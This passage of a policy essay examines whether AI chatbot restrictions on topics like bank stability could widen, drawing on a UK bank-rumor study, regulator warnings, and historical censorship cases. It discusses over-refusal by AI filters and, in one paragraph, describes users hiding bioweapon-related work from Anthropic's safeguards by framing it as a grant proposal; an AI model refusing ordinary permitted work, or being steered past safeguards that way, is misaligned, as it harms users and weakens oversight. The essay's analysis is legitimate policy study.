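OpenAI's usage policies restrict some financial services and deceptive acts, but not finance as a subject. The rule on professional advice no longer names financial advice. However, investment advice can require a license, so a start-up that sells automated investment plans may still need to involve a licensed professional. The rule doesn't apply to a user who asks ChatGPT how to divide a pension between shares and bonds.

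OpenAI's ban on fraud prohibits using ChatGPT to promote a fake investment, but it does not prohibit asking how such schemes work. As in medicine, the rule on professional advice could still widen if the company started to treat general explanations as personal advice, because even a general question, such as whether interest rates are likely to fall, matters to almost anyone with a mortgage.

### A British study of AI-made rumors

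In February 2025 the research company Say No to Disinfo and the communications firm Fenimore Harper tried to estimate how much AI-made rumors could harm banks. ABA Banking Journal's *Study suggests AI-generated ‘fake news’ could harm banks* (2025) reports that they used generative AI to produce headlines, websites and social media posts suggesting that customers' money wasn't safe. They then showed the material to people in the UK and asked them what they would do.

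Of the 500 people polled, 33.6% said they were extremely likely to move their money and 27.2% said they were somewhat likely, according to Tech Monitor. About 80% said they would probably share the material. The researchers estimated that 1,000 adverts would lead at least 405 people to move their money. They must have discounted the answers somewhat, because the two groups add up to 60.8%, or 608 people in 1,000. Multiplying 405 by an average balance of £8,267 gives about £3.3 million, which the researchers raised to £10.7 million to allow for sharing.

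The most quoted figure is that £10 of advertising could lead customers to move as much as £1 million. That would require about 121 people with the average balance of £8,267 to move all of it. This seems implausible, since most people scroll past adverts, whereas the researchers showed the material directly to their respondents. People also often don't do what they tell pollsters they will, particularly if it means opening an account at another bank. And the average balance was far below the £85,000 that Britain's deposit guarantee then covered, so most of these people had little reason to withdraw their money.

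Even if the estimate were right, £10.7 million would be a trivial loss for a large bank. A real run would need the rumor to keep spreading after the adverts stopped, and a one-time poll can't show whether it would.

The reported figures don't compare AI-made rumors with human-written ones, so they don't measure uplift. In one test the researchers generated 1,000 tweets in under a minute, which suggests AI's main contribution is volume. The OECD's *AI-Driven Fake News Could Trigger Bank Runs, UK Study Warns* (2025) classifies the study as evidence of a possible future harm because the study did not report an actual run. The poll gives banks good reason to watch for fake customers and fake news sites, but it is weak evidence for restricting what a chatbot can explain about banks.

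### What regulators have warned about

In November 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from the G20 and other countries, warned about AI's risks to finance, including disinformation, fraud and *herding* (Schickler, 2024, *AI use poses risks to global financial system, standard-setters warn*). Herding happens when many investors make the same decision at once. The Board thought malicious users of generative AI could cause "acute crises", including bank runs and flash crashes, which are sudden collapses in market prices.

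Later warnings put more emphasis on other dangers. The Bank of England and the European Systemic Risk Board published reports in July 2026 on the risks AI models pose to financial institutions, according to PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026). At the end of August, Andrew Bailey, who heads both the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, wrote to the G20's finance ministers. Martin (2026) reports in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* that Bailey called cyber risk from frontier AI the "most immediate concern" for the global financial system. In the letter, Bailey urged financial firms and technology providers to prepare for disruption at several firms at once.

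EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) covers a November speech by Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve. Barr warned that AI agents, which can carry out tasks for their users, might move deposits faster than banks could respond. He also worried about traders who rely on a few models trained on overlapping data, because these models may react to news in similar ways.

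Experts interviewed in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026) thought AI agents were unlikely to cause a bank run any time soon, because of technical hurdles and because depositors seldom move their money. A capable agent could eventually make depositors somewhat more willing to move it by doing the work for them. Restricting what models may discuss would do little to prevent such a run, because an agent can move money without discussing banks with anyone. Limits on how quickly agents can transfer deposits would address the danger more directly.

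Bailey and the British researchers mostly proposed preparation, monitoring and contingency plans. They did not ask AI companies to stop their models from discussing weak banks, but a regulator who wanted such a rule could already cite the Board's talk of "acute crises".

### China's restrictions on market talk

China restricts financial discussion much more directly. It tightened control of information after its stock market crashed in 2015. In 2018, as growth slowed and a trade war with the United States worsened, it told reporters not to cover certain economic topics. The Bank of Finland's research institute BOFIT (2021) describes a two-month campaign that also banned circulating foreign reports that "falsely" interpreted Chinese financial news.

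More recent campaigns have included AI-made content. Reuters' *China to crack down on stock market fake news* reports that the securities regulator promised to work with police against false market news, which AI was making easier to produce. The South China Morning Post's *China’s internet watchdog cracks down on false financial claims, stock touting online* describes another campaign, in which regulators acted against accounts that sold stock tips as guaranteed wins or encouraged people to resist debt collection.

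In December 2025 the regulators penalized accounts that had invented government policies, used AI to generate false content or illegally promoted stocks, according to Caixin's *China Targets AI-Generated Misinformation, Illegal Stock Tips in New Cleanup* (2025). Caixin's *Chinese Stock Platform Bans 22 Accounts in Market Misinformation Crackdown* (2026) reports that a month later the investor platform Xueqiu permanently suspended 22 accounts as part of a related campaign.

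Officials objected to invented policies and investment fraud, which most governments would also act against. China Daily reports that they also objected to accounts that had "maliciously aggregated" negative information about companies and financial institutions, or had "arbitrarily" predicted stock movements. Someone can aggregate negative information without saying anything false, and a chatbot does much the same when a user asks it to list a bank's problems.

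These campaigns targeted people's social media accounts, not chatbots. Chinese chatbots must follow the country's general content rules, but that doesn't show whether they avoid questions about weak banks. Researchers could test this by asking them about banks in several countries.

Outside state censorship, there is no clear example of a rule that stops AI models from discussing financial stability. A hidden rule could exist, because companies don't publish all their instructions and most tests of refusals have focused on other subjects. But weapons filters have not visibly spread to financial stability in the way critics predict. China's controls don't support the prediction either, because they grew out of a stock market crash and a wider system of censorship, years before any company had a weapons filter for a chatbot.

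### Two requests about the same bank

Suppose a woman with $400,000 in an American regional bank asks a chatbot why investors consider the bank weak. The chatbot uses the bank's published accounts to explain that the bonds it holds lost value when interest rates rose, and that many of its deposits exceed the insured limit of $250,000. She moves $150,000 elsewhere. Her withdrawal slightly weakens the bank, but a refusal to answer would have protected the bank by leaving that $150,000 uninsured.

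A chatbot used by millions could give many depositors the same warning, possibly a wrong one, on the same day. That risk is a good reason for the chatbot to give the date of its figures, separate facts from predictions and explain deposit insurance. It is a weaker reason for refusing to answer, since depositors who get no answer may turn to rumors.

Now suppose a man asks for a thousand posts by invented customers who say the bank won't let them withdraw. The chatbot should refuse because the posts would be false. It should also refuse if he wants the invented customers to make only true claims about the bonds, because a thousand fake customers would still mislead people about how many depositors are worried. In Diamond and Dybvig's account, what depositors believe about this can determine whether they run. A ban on fake customers covers both requests and applies equally to fake restaurant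 reviews, so it doesn't need to mention banks.

Some requests for alarming posts about banks are legitimate. *Bank Run, Interrupted* used a language model to simulate depositors, showed them a viral panic post and tested how different messages from the bank affected withdrawals. Such research could help banks calm a real panic, but a filter that blocked every alarming post about a bank would hinder it.

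An attacker could also request the posts one at a time, and each would look like an ordinary complaint. To catch this, a company has to look for patterns across many requests and at what the user does with the answers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a covert influence campaign in which an article on a website called Germany's former "traffic-light coalition" the "Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages, so OpenAI's investigators concluded that someone had probably machine-translated the article. They could use that clue without stopping ChatGPT from discussing German politics.

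## What happened to earlier restrictions that began narrow?

Restrictions on chatbots are only a few years old, too young to show where a narrow rule ends up after a decade or two. Governments and companies have restricted other kinds of information for much longer. Some of those restrictions spread far beyond their first target, while others stayed on it or ended:

| Restriction | First scope | Later scope | Who could extend it | Main influence |
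|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech rules on social media, 2005–2023 | Hateful or racist posts | Also stereotypes, conspiracy theories and denial of atrocities on some platforms | Each company | Demands for equal treatment, imitation |
| British web blocking, 2004–2026 | Child-abuse images | Also pirated films, counterfeit goods and fake medicines | Courts | Lower costs |
| Russia's website blacklist, 2012–2022 | Child-abuse images, drugs, suicide | Also protest calls, "fake news" and independent reporting on the war in Ukraine | Parliament, officials and prosecutors | Political power, lower costs |
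| Shared database of terrorist content, 2016–2021 | The most extreme images and videos | Also attackers' manifestos, publications and links | The member companies | Equal treatment after an attack |
| Banknote detection, 1990s to today | Banknotes | Banknotes | Central banks and manufacturers | A detector that suits only banknotes |
| The H5N1 papers, 2011–2012 | Methods in two papers | None: both appeared in full | An advisory board and two journals | New evidence |
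| American nuclear secrecy, 1946 to today | Nearly all nuclear information | Mainly weapons, and the security of nuclear sites | Congress and officials | Civilian demand, publication elsewhere |

Nuclear secrecy began broad, but it is the closest precedent for restricting knowledge about weapons of mass destruction.

### Hate speech on eight platforms

*Scope Creep* (Mchangama, Fanlo and Alkiviadou, 2023) traces the hate-speech rules of Facebook, Instagram, Reddit, Snapchat, TikTok, Tumblr, Twitter and YouTube from each platform's founding to March 2023. Most of the old rules came from the Wayback Machine, an archive of past web pages. For each year, the paper records which of 15 kinds of content each platform banned and which *protected characteristics* (traits such as race or religion) its rules named.

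Their percentages translate into these numbers of platforms, out of eight:

| Content banned | 2014 | 2018 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech in general | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Threats or incitement to violence against protected groups | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Support for organized hate | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Slurs | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Denying or mocking historical atrocities | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Harmful stereotypes | 0 | 1 | 3 |
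| Conspiracy theories about protected groups | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The average number of protected characteristics rose from fewer than five before 2011 to eight in 2017 and twelve in 2020. The platforms added characteristics such as caste, pregnancy and veteran status.

YouTube's rules both narrowed and widened over time. In 2006 they banned slurs and malicious stereotypes. YouTube dropped both from the rule in mid-2008 but expanded its list of protected characteristics from five to nine that year. In 2019 it restored the bans on slurs and stereotypes and added bans on dehumanizing language, conspiracy theories and the denial of well-documented events. It also added an exception for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic videos.

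YouTube's removals for hate speech only loosely matched the breadth of its rule. It removed 18,950 videos for hate speech in the last quarter of 2018 and 88,589 a year later, after widening the rule. Hate speech then fell from 1.5% of all removed videos to 0.7% by the second quarter of 2020, although YouTube had not narrowed the rule.

Some growth in the written rules wouldn't count as scope creep. YouTube's first terms of use, in 2005, banned material that was "hateful or racially, ethnically or otherwise objectionable", which could cover almost any offensive video, so a later list of specific bans may have told users more about the rules without restricting them further. Bans on incitement to violence also follow human-rights law, which requires states to prohibit such incitement when it comes from national, racial or religious hatred.

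The bans on conspiracy theories and on denying atrocities are better examples of creep, because a post that breaks them can be false and insulting without encouraging anyone to attack people. Companies could still defend these bans by arguing that hostile posts frighten minorities into silence, but that argument could also justify many more rules.

Mchangama and colleagues suspect that groups demanded the protection other groups already had, which Volokh calls censorship envy, but they don't claim to have shown it. A 2017 German law under which platforms could be fined for leaving up illegal posts can't fully explain why the rules widened, since platforms widened them both before and after it. Imitation probably played a part. Twitter and Reddit operated for more than a decade before they banned hate speech, and their first lists of protected characteristics were far longer than other platforms'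 first lists. Reddit is the only one of the eight platforms that hadn't widened its policy since adopting it, but the policy dates only from 2020.

A company that can widen its rules on its own can also narrow them. In January 2025, Meta dropped several restrictions on posts about immigration and gender, saying the rules were out of touch with mainstream debate.

### British web blocking

In Britain, the technology for blocking child-abuse images was later used to block other material, but the list of those images was not expanded to include it. The internet industry founded the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) in 1996, after the government threatened internet providers with prosecution. *Internet Censorship in the United Kingdom* (McIntyre, 2018) describes how the IWF first told its members to remove illegal posts and then, in 2004, began sending providers a list of web addresses to block.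 The list holds about 500 addresses at a time. The telecoms company BT was the first to block them, using a system known as Cleanfeed. No law required this, but the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, threatened to introduce one unless the whole industry joined in.

In 2011 six film studios asked the High Court to make BT block Newzbin2, a website that gave access to pirated films. They had already won a case against its predecessor, but Newzbin2's unknown operators had moved abroad. SCL's *Online Copyright Infringement* (2011) reports that the studios regarded the application as a test case and planned to seek the same order against the other large internet providers.

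The judge granted the order. According to a digest of the ruling, *Twentieth Century Fox Film Corp and Others v British Telecommunications Plc*, BT had proclaimed that it could prevent other abuse of its systems, so it could not now deny that ability. BT also argued that the order would violate free expression because no law clearly provided for it. The European Audiovisual Observatory explains that the court found such an order foreseeable under a British statute and an EU directive. The final text, which SCL's *Newzbin Block* (2011) reprints, gave BT 14 days to comply and accepted Cleanfeed as a way to do so.

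The court's power to order blocking came from copyright law, but without Cleanfeed, BT could have argued much more strongly that blocking would be too difficult or expensive. This is an example of Volokh's cost-lowering mechanism, in which one restriction reduces the cost of imposing the next.

In 2014 the jeweler Cartier persuaded the High Court that providers should also block sites selling counterfeit goods, although no statute gave trade-mark owners that right. Open Rights Group's *Victory on Supreme Court web blocking judgement* describes the result. The group intervened in the case and convinced the court that such orders should expire after two years, so that someone would check whether each block was still valid. In 2018 the Supreme Court added that trade-mark owners must pay the providers' reasonable costs of complying.

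Trade-mark owners paid only the extra cost of each new block, not the cost of the blocking system itself. Kluwer Trademark Blog's *UK Supreme Court decides brand owners pay costs implementing blocking injunctions* (2018) notes that the providers agreed to leave the system out because they used such systems anyway for child-abuse images and parental controls.

Website blocking extended to public health in October 2025, when Novo Nordisk, which makes the weight-loss drug semaglutide, obtained an order against four sites implicated in selling counterfeit and unlicensed medicines. UK Human Rights Blog's *Novo Nordisk and others v BT and others [2026] EWHC 1553 (CH)* (2026) calls this the first use of the system in that field. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *UK court weighs in to stop counterfeit pharmaceuticals* reports that a later order lets the company "self-certify" further sites without returning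 to court. ISPreview's *Rights Holders Gain More Control to Block UK Access* (2026) reports that film companies also won more flexible orders in May 2026, and that internet providers had by then blocked hundreds of piracy sites, or thousands including copies.

Few people would defend the sale of fake injections, and a judge considered the case for each new category. But even when each extension is reasonable, the resulting system can be poorly maintained. Open Rights Group's *Internet Regulation Part I* (2020) reported that 38% of copyright blocks were in error. Many of the blocked domains no longer qualified for blocking.

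The IWF's own remit, by contrast, narrowed. It had reluctantly accepted responsibility for obscene adult material, extreme pornography and hate speech, but by mid-2017 it had given up all three. Ken Macdonald, a former head of the prosecution service, had recommended such a change. In *A Human Rights Audit of the Internet Watch Foundation*, he explained that analysts can usually identify child-abuse images easily, but need fairly complex legal reasoning to decide whether adult pornography is illegal. The IWF had not acted on any adult pornography in 2011/12 anyway.

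The Internet Watch Foundation also had its own reasons to keep its scope narrow. In its *Annual and Charity Report* for 2011, the incoming chair credited the foundation's achievements to its "tight remit". The foundation kept computer-generated images off the blocking list, although some are illegal, because it feared they would flood the system and weaken public support.

A list can acquire a new use even if its contents stay the same. BT had designed Cleanfeed so that it could not identify people who tried to open a blocked page. But in 2006, a pilot project in 2,500 schools began reporting such attempts to the police. McIntyre found that the project produced 12 reports in ten years, two of them false positives, and led to one criminal charge and one caution. The company behind the project then sold the system to other schools, with a police list of terrorist material added.

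*Internet blocking law and governance in the United Kingdom* (McIntyre, 2014) rejects the idea that Cleanfeed proves blocking would work for other content, such as websites that glorify terrorism. The thesis treats child-abuse images as a best case for blocking and other material as much more problematic. McIntyre's earlier chapter, *Child Abuse Images and Cleanfeeds* (2013), records that blocking met opposition even for child-abuse images. Public pressure forced the German government to abandon a blocking law, and the European Parliament rejected mandatory blocking.

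### Russia's blacklist

Russia's parliament created a national blacklist of websites in July 2012, and it took effect that November. Officials could add a page without a court order if it contained child-abuse images, encouraged drug use or described methods of suicide. Russian-language Wikipedia closed for a day in protest and warned that the law could lead to censorship like China's.

Blocking was soon extended to pirated films, under a law that took effect in August 2013. From February 2014 the prosecutor general could order providers to block calls for riots, "extremist" activity or unauthorized protests, again without a court order. Six weeks later, providers blocked three opposition news sites and the blog of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. In 2019 parliament also allowed blocking of "fake news" and insults to the state. After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, officials blocked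 Facebook, Instagram and many independent news outlets.

The protesters' prediction came true, but nobody can say how much the first list contributed. In the summer of 2012 parliament also raised fines for illegal protests, made libel a crime again and required politically active groups with foreign funding to register as "foreign agents". A government so determined to restrict opposition would probably have blocked opposition sites even without the list. But the list made the later steps easier and faster, because there was already an agency responsible for blocking and providers were used to obeying it.

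Nobody with power over Russia's list of blocked websites wanted to limit it. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2020 that Russia had violated the right to free expression by blocking several websites, but the court could not unblock them.

### The shared database of terrorist content

In December 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced that they would share *hashes* (digital fingerprints) of terrorist images and videos. When one company removes a video, it can add its hash to a shared database, and the others can use it to find copies on their own services. The companies said that they would include only the most extreme material and that each would decide for itself whether to remove a match.

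In *Extremist Speech, Compelled Conformity, and Censorship Creep*, the law professor Citron (2018) argued that this was more a response to government pressure than a free choice. The companies had already promised the European Commission that they would respond to reports of hate speech within 24 hours. In a shorter version for the Cato Institute, Citron points out that they announced the database one day before the Commission sharply criticized how they were keeping that promise.

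Citron's "censorship creep" has two main causes, according to AcaWiki's *Extremist Speech and Compelled Conformity*. One is unclear definitions, which let governments stretch a term such as "violent extremist material" to cover political dissent. The other is a system, such as the database, that turns separate decisions into a routine. Companies also apply their terms of service worldwide, so a removal that European officials want can affect users everywhere, whereas a European court order would usually affect only users in its own country.

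The database did widen, though not in the way Citron feared most. In March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed part of the attack on Facebook. The companies added hashes of more than 800 versions of the video and created an emergency procedure for similar videos. Until then they had concentrated on groups under United Nations sanctions, most of them Islamist. The gunman was a white supremacist who belonged to no listed group. In 2021 the organization that now runs the database announced it would also cover attackers' manifestos, terrorist publications and links to such material.

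Adding the Christchurch video closed a gap, because it was the kind of terrorist propaganda the companies had wanted to stop. They would have struggled to explain why they shared hashes of Islamist videos but not of this one. Adding manifestos carries more risk, because journalists and historians also need to read and quote them.

A file has the same hash whether someone posts it as propaganda or as evidence, so hash matching can't distinguish between the two. YouTube had a similar problem in 2017, when its own software removed many videos in which Syrian activists had documented attacks on civilians. Outsiders can't inspect the shared database's contents, so they can't check how often it leads to such mistakes.

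### Banknotes

Many color copiers will not copy money. Some detect a pattern of five small circles, which the computer scientist Markus Kuhn noticed on euro notes and several other currencies in 2002. Image-editing programs use a different detector, which a group of central banks supplies to software companies. Adobe built it into Photoshop in 2003 without announcing it, and customers found out when the program would not open their scans of banknotes.

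More than twenty years later, the detectors still target banknotes. They have always blocked some lawful work, but that problem has not spread. For example, American law permits a one-sided color picture of a banknote if it is much smaller or larger than the real thing, yet the detector can still block a designer from making one.

Photoshop's block on copying banknotes could have stayed narrow without anyone resisting a temptation to extend it. A photo agency might well have liked Photoshop to refuse copies of its pictures, but the detector looks for features that central banks design into their notes. The agency would have had to put the same features into its photographs or pay for a different detector, so extending the system would have cost almost as much as starting again.

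Another measure against counterfeiting, the tiny yellow dots that many color laser printers put on every page, was much easier to reuse for other purposes. The dots encode the date and the printer's serial number. In 2017 outside analysts found them on a leaked American intelligence report that the news site The Intercept had published. Investigators had other evidence against the leaker, Reality Winner, but the dots can help trace any document that carries them.

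### The H5N1 papers

By late 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had made versions of H5N1 that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government, recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments. The board had never recommended this for a paper before.

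The advice lasted about three months. In February 2012 experts at a World Health Organization meeting favored publishing both papers in full after a delay. On March 30 the board reconsidered, based on revised papers and new data. It voted unanimously in favor of publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 in favor of publishing Fouchier's. The danger now looked smaller, partly because ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air had not died from it. Officials had also found no workable way to give the details only to scientists who needed them. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

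This restriction was easy to reverse because it covered two papers, came from a body that could only advise, and depended on a risk assessment that new data could change. But as the restriction on publication ended, virologists applying for grants faced new ones. The day before the board changed its advice, the American government issued a policy for reviewing research on a list of dangerous pathogens. From 2014 to 2017 it also paused funding for some experiments that might make influenza and certain coronaviruses more dangerous.

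Restrictions on AI have since reopened the question of publication, because a developer that filters its model's training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did, may exclude research that the board allowed journals to publish.

### Nuclear weapons and The Progressive

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made nearly all information about nuclear weapons and nuclear energy secret from the moment it existed, even if a private citizen had worked it out. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission destroyed 3,000 copies of *Scientific American* because of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. From 1954 Congress and the commission opened up much of the information companies needed to build civilian power stations, but kept weapon designs secret.

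In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had never had access to secret documents and relied on public sources, interviews and visits to nuclear plants. The government sued, and in March Judge Robert Warren blocked publication, reasoning that a mistake in the magazine's favor could lead to nuclear war.

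That September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the same information. Blocking the magazine no longer served a purpose, and the government dropped its case. The magazine published Morland's article in its November issue. Because the government withdrew, no appeals court decided whether it may ban people from publishing ideas they have worked out for themselves, and that power is still written into the law.

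Nuclear secrecy has also widened within its own field. In 1981 Congress let officials restrict some unclassified information about the security of nuclear facilities. In the 1990s, though, the Department of Energy released a good deal of old material. In eighty years the law has not become a general power to stop magazines from discussing dangerous science. It may have helped that the subject is unusual, since an official who wants to restrict an article on chemistry or disease can't easily argue that it concerns nuclear weapon design.

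### Why the cases give no rate

The table can't show how often narrow restrictions widen. About half of its seven cases did, but they were deliberately chosen to include both successes and failures. Published accounts can also overstate the rate, because people write about restrictions mostly when they widen, and a rule that has stayed the same for twenty years is rarely news. Suppose governments and companies adopt 100 narrow restrictions and 10 of them widen. If writers cover 8 of those 10 but only 3 of the 90 that stayed narrow, 8 of the 11 published cases, or 73%, will have widened, although the true rate is 10%.

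The public record may also understate how often narrow restrictions widen. The IWF's list and the terrorist-content database are both secret, so either could have widened without anyone outside noticing.

*Scope Creep* partly avoids this problem because Mchangama and colleagues chose the eight platforms for their size, global reach and public rules, and only then found that seven had widened their policies. But the platforms copied one another and faced many of the same advertisers, campaigners and governments in the same years, so they are closer to one large case than to eight independent ones.

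### What separates the two groups

An exact target seems to help prevent scope creep only if the category is clearly defined and the technology can't easily be used on other targets. The banknote detector recognizes little besides banknotes. Cleanfeed also had an exact target, a list of about 500 addresses, but it could block any other address just as easily. Hash matching is exact too, but people decide which files to add, using a definition of terrorism that can be broadened.

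Restrictions in Britain widened despite the need for outside approval, because the courts approved every new category. But court approval made the process slower and more public than in Russia, where officials and prosecutors could act without a court. British judges heard objections, set an expiry date and made trade-mark owners pay. The 2026 order for Novo Nordisk weakens that check, since the company can now add sites by itself.

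The most common feature of the restrictions that widened was a single owner under pressure, but restrictions with such an owner didn't always widen. Social media companies controlled their own rules and added to them under pressure, as Facebook did with its COVID-19 list. The IWF had as much control over its list and faced pressure from the Home Office, yet it dropped subjects. This may be because the IWF's public support depended on dealing with material almost everybody condemns, whereas a platform could usually calm critics by adding another rule. This explanation fits the cases, but there are too few of them to test it.

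An AI company's weapons filter shares features with several of these cases. The company can retrain its classifier to cover another subject, much as BT could add an address to Cleanfeed, and it usually needs nobody's permission. The filter relies on a written description of what to block, which has to separate vaccine research from weapons research and is much less exact than the features of a banknote. But BT lost hardly any customers by blocking Newzbin2, while Anthropic's biology filter turned away paying laboratories, which gave the company a reason to narrow it without a court order. That commercial pressure would be much weaker for a subject that few paying customers need, such as criticism of a foreign government.

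## How can a restriction be written so that it stays narrow?

Someone has to write down what a weapons filter should block before a developer can train it. Careful wording makes any later broadening of the rule easier to notice and harder to defend, though it can't stop a determined company or government from replacing the rule. Human-rights law has the most developed standard for wording restrictions narrowly.

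### The three-part test

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty of 1966, protects the freedom to "seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds". A state that limits this freedom has to meet three requirements:

- *Legality*: the law sets out the limit clearly enough for people to know what it forbids.
- *Legitimate aim*: the limit protects other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals.
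- *Necessity and proportionality*: no less intrusive measure would achieve the aim, and the limit doesn't cost more than the aim justifies.

The treaty binds states, so a company that fails the test breaks no law. But such standards protect listeners as well as speakers, which is a reason to apply them to chatbots. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) discusses legal scholars who argue that machine-generated speech deserves protection even when a restriction silences no human speaker. In 2021 Irene Khan, as the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, argued that companies can benefit too, because rules that follow these standards help them resist government pressure to remove lawful speech.

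Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues applied the test to the written rules of the eight companies whose models they tried out in 2025. xAI had no rules on hate speech or disinformation. The other seven did as follows:

| Requirement | Met for hate speech | Met for disinformation |
|---|---|---|
| A precise list of protected groups | 1 of 7 | Not applicable |
| A description of the banned content | 3 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
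| The specific harm that justifies the ban | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Exemptions for users such as journalists | 0 of 7 | Not applicable |
| A stated legitimate aim | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Signs that the company weighed milder measures | 4 of 7 | 4 of 7 |

The researchers marked generously, passing Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the last requirement because they had published efforts to reduce refusals, although their rules didn't compare one measure with another. In the 2026 paper *Position*, Calvet-Bademunt turned the test into checkable criteria for disinformation rules and applied them to eight providers' policies as of January 21, 2026. The policies still had vague bans, poorly defined harms and little discussion of milder alternatives.

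A clear policy doesn't guarantee a model that answers more questions. In the 2025 report, Mistral earned only 4 of 16 points for its terms and policies, yet its model answered 95% of the political prompts. Anthropic earned 7 points, and its model answered 73%. xAI earned the most points, 11, and had no rules on either subject.

The list of legitimate aims is also too broad to keep a rule narrow. An official could defend a ban on discussing weak banks as a matter of public order, and a ban on discussing vaccine side effects as a matter of public health. Keeping a rule narrow therefore depends mostly on requiring clear wording and necessity.

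### Naming the harm and the help

A rule can name a subject, such as virology, a harm, such as biological weapons, or the help that leads to the harm, such as instructions for making a virus more contagious. If it names only the subject, it also restricts answers to students and doctors. If it names only the harm, staff have to guess which answers contribute to it, and a nervous reviewer may decide that all of virology does. Naming both the harm and the help leaves much less to guess.

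OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a definition that rule writers could borrow. It rates a model's biological ability "High" if the model can meaningfully help novices (people with only a basic technical background) create known biological or chemical threats. The help must go beyond what they could have got with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. OpenAI uses this definition to decide when a model needs safeguards, not to judge single answers. But it specifies who gets the help, what the help leads to and what to compare it with, so it would not cover a general account of bird flu in cattle.

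A single request often doesn't reveal what the answer is for. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes users who tried to hide the purpose of their work from Anthropic's safeguards. One was reportedly a scientist who wanted help with a grant proposal to genetically modify the chikungunya virus. Helping with a grant proposal is ordinary office work, so a reviewer may have to look at the whole project to see any danger. The rule should therefore cover a series of requests whose answers together provide the forbidden help.

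### Conditions for adding a subject

A company can also decide in advance what evidence it needs before it adds a subject. The five criteria in OpenAI's framework, which OpenAI (2026) describes as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, determine which dangers the company tracks most closely. They don't decide what its models refuse to discuss, but a company could use them for that too. Help with engineering a virus plausibly meets all five. Bank rumors and false health claims do less well:

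| Criterion | Bank rumors | False health claims |
|---|---|---|
| *Plausible*: a causal path leads from the model to severe harm | Yes, if a run spreads to other banks | Yes, if many people refuse a vaccine in an epidemic |
| *Measurable*: tests closely track the danger | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| *Severe*: thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Only in a general banking crisis | Possible in a large epidemic |
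| *Net new*: not possible with the tools of 2021 | Mostly no | Mostly no |
| *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly prevent it | Yes, a run can take a day | Usually no, since officials have time to respond |

A danger has to meet every criterion, so threats to financial stability and public health both fail. Neither threat depends on advanced AI, since rumors set off bank runs in 1907 and Facebook was already removing false claims about COVID-19 vaccines in 2020. Measurement is also a problem, because a company can test whether a model writes a convincing rumor but not whether depositors would act on it.

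Someone determined to add bank rumors to the restricted topics could exploit the wording of "net new". Under OpenAI's definition, a danger also counts as new if AI makes it possible at a larger scale, at a lower cost or for a different kind of attacker. A model that writes 1,000 alarming posts in a minute lowers the cost of writing them. OpenAI could close this gap by requiring evidence that the old cost had prevented the harm. That evidence is weak for rumors, because getting depositors to believe them is harder than writing them.

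The criteria can also exclude real dangers. When OpenAI published them, some experts praised the new framework's clearer risk categories, while others were concerned about the changes, according to Fortune (2025). The last criterion is especially debatable for persuasion, which OpenAI stopped tracking. If a model persuaded enough people of something false, they might see no reason to undo the result.

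A model can still refuse some questions about a topic that fails the criteria. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to a list for further research, partly because nobody can fully study them without classified information, but its models still have safeguards against high-risk questions about building them. Similarly, an ordinary ban on fraud can cover posts by fake bank customers.

OpenAI's framework also lets the company reduce its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. It must first confirm that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. A topic restriction could include a similar condition, since withholding an answer achieves little once anyone can get it elsewhere.

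### Closed lists and open descriptions

Mistral's usage policy bans promoting hate or discrimination based on eight traits, including race, religion, disability status and caste. Anthropic's policy has a similar list that ends with "any other identifying trait". A cruel joke about accountants clearly doesn't break Mistral's rule, but it might break Anthropic's, because a profession could count as an identifying trait.

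A closed list is harder to widen quietly. Mistral would have to change the text to add a ninth trait, and anyone could compare the versions. But every relevant document has to use the same list. When Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues collected the policies, Mistral's separate terms of service contained a list ending in "etc."

People can get around a closed list. The American government's March 2012 policy on risky pathogen research covered 15 agents and toxins and seven kinds of experiment, such as making an agent spread more easily. A project needed review only if it involved both a listed agent and a listed kind of experiment. H5N1 was on the list of agents, but the SARS coronavirus, which had killed nearly 800 people in 2002 and 2003, was not. A scientist could therefore have made it more contagious without a review under that policy.

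A reasonable compromise for a chatbot is a rule that lists every forbidden kind of help but leaves the list of pathogens open. An attacker then gains nothing by switching to an unlisted virus, and the company can't extend the rule to bank runs without adding a new kind of help to the list. Staff will still sometimes disagree about whether a particular virus is dangerous enough for the rule to cover.

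A very detailed list would also reveal to attackers which techniques are most useful. The company could publish a list of the kinds of help it forbids and share the detailed examples only with outside experts.

### Permitted cases

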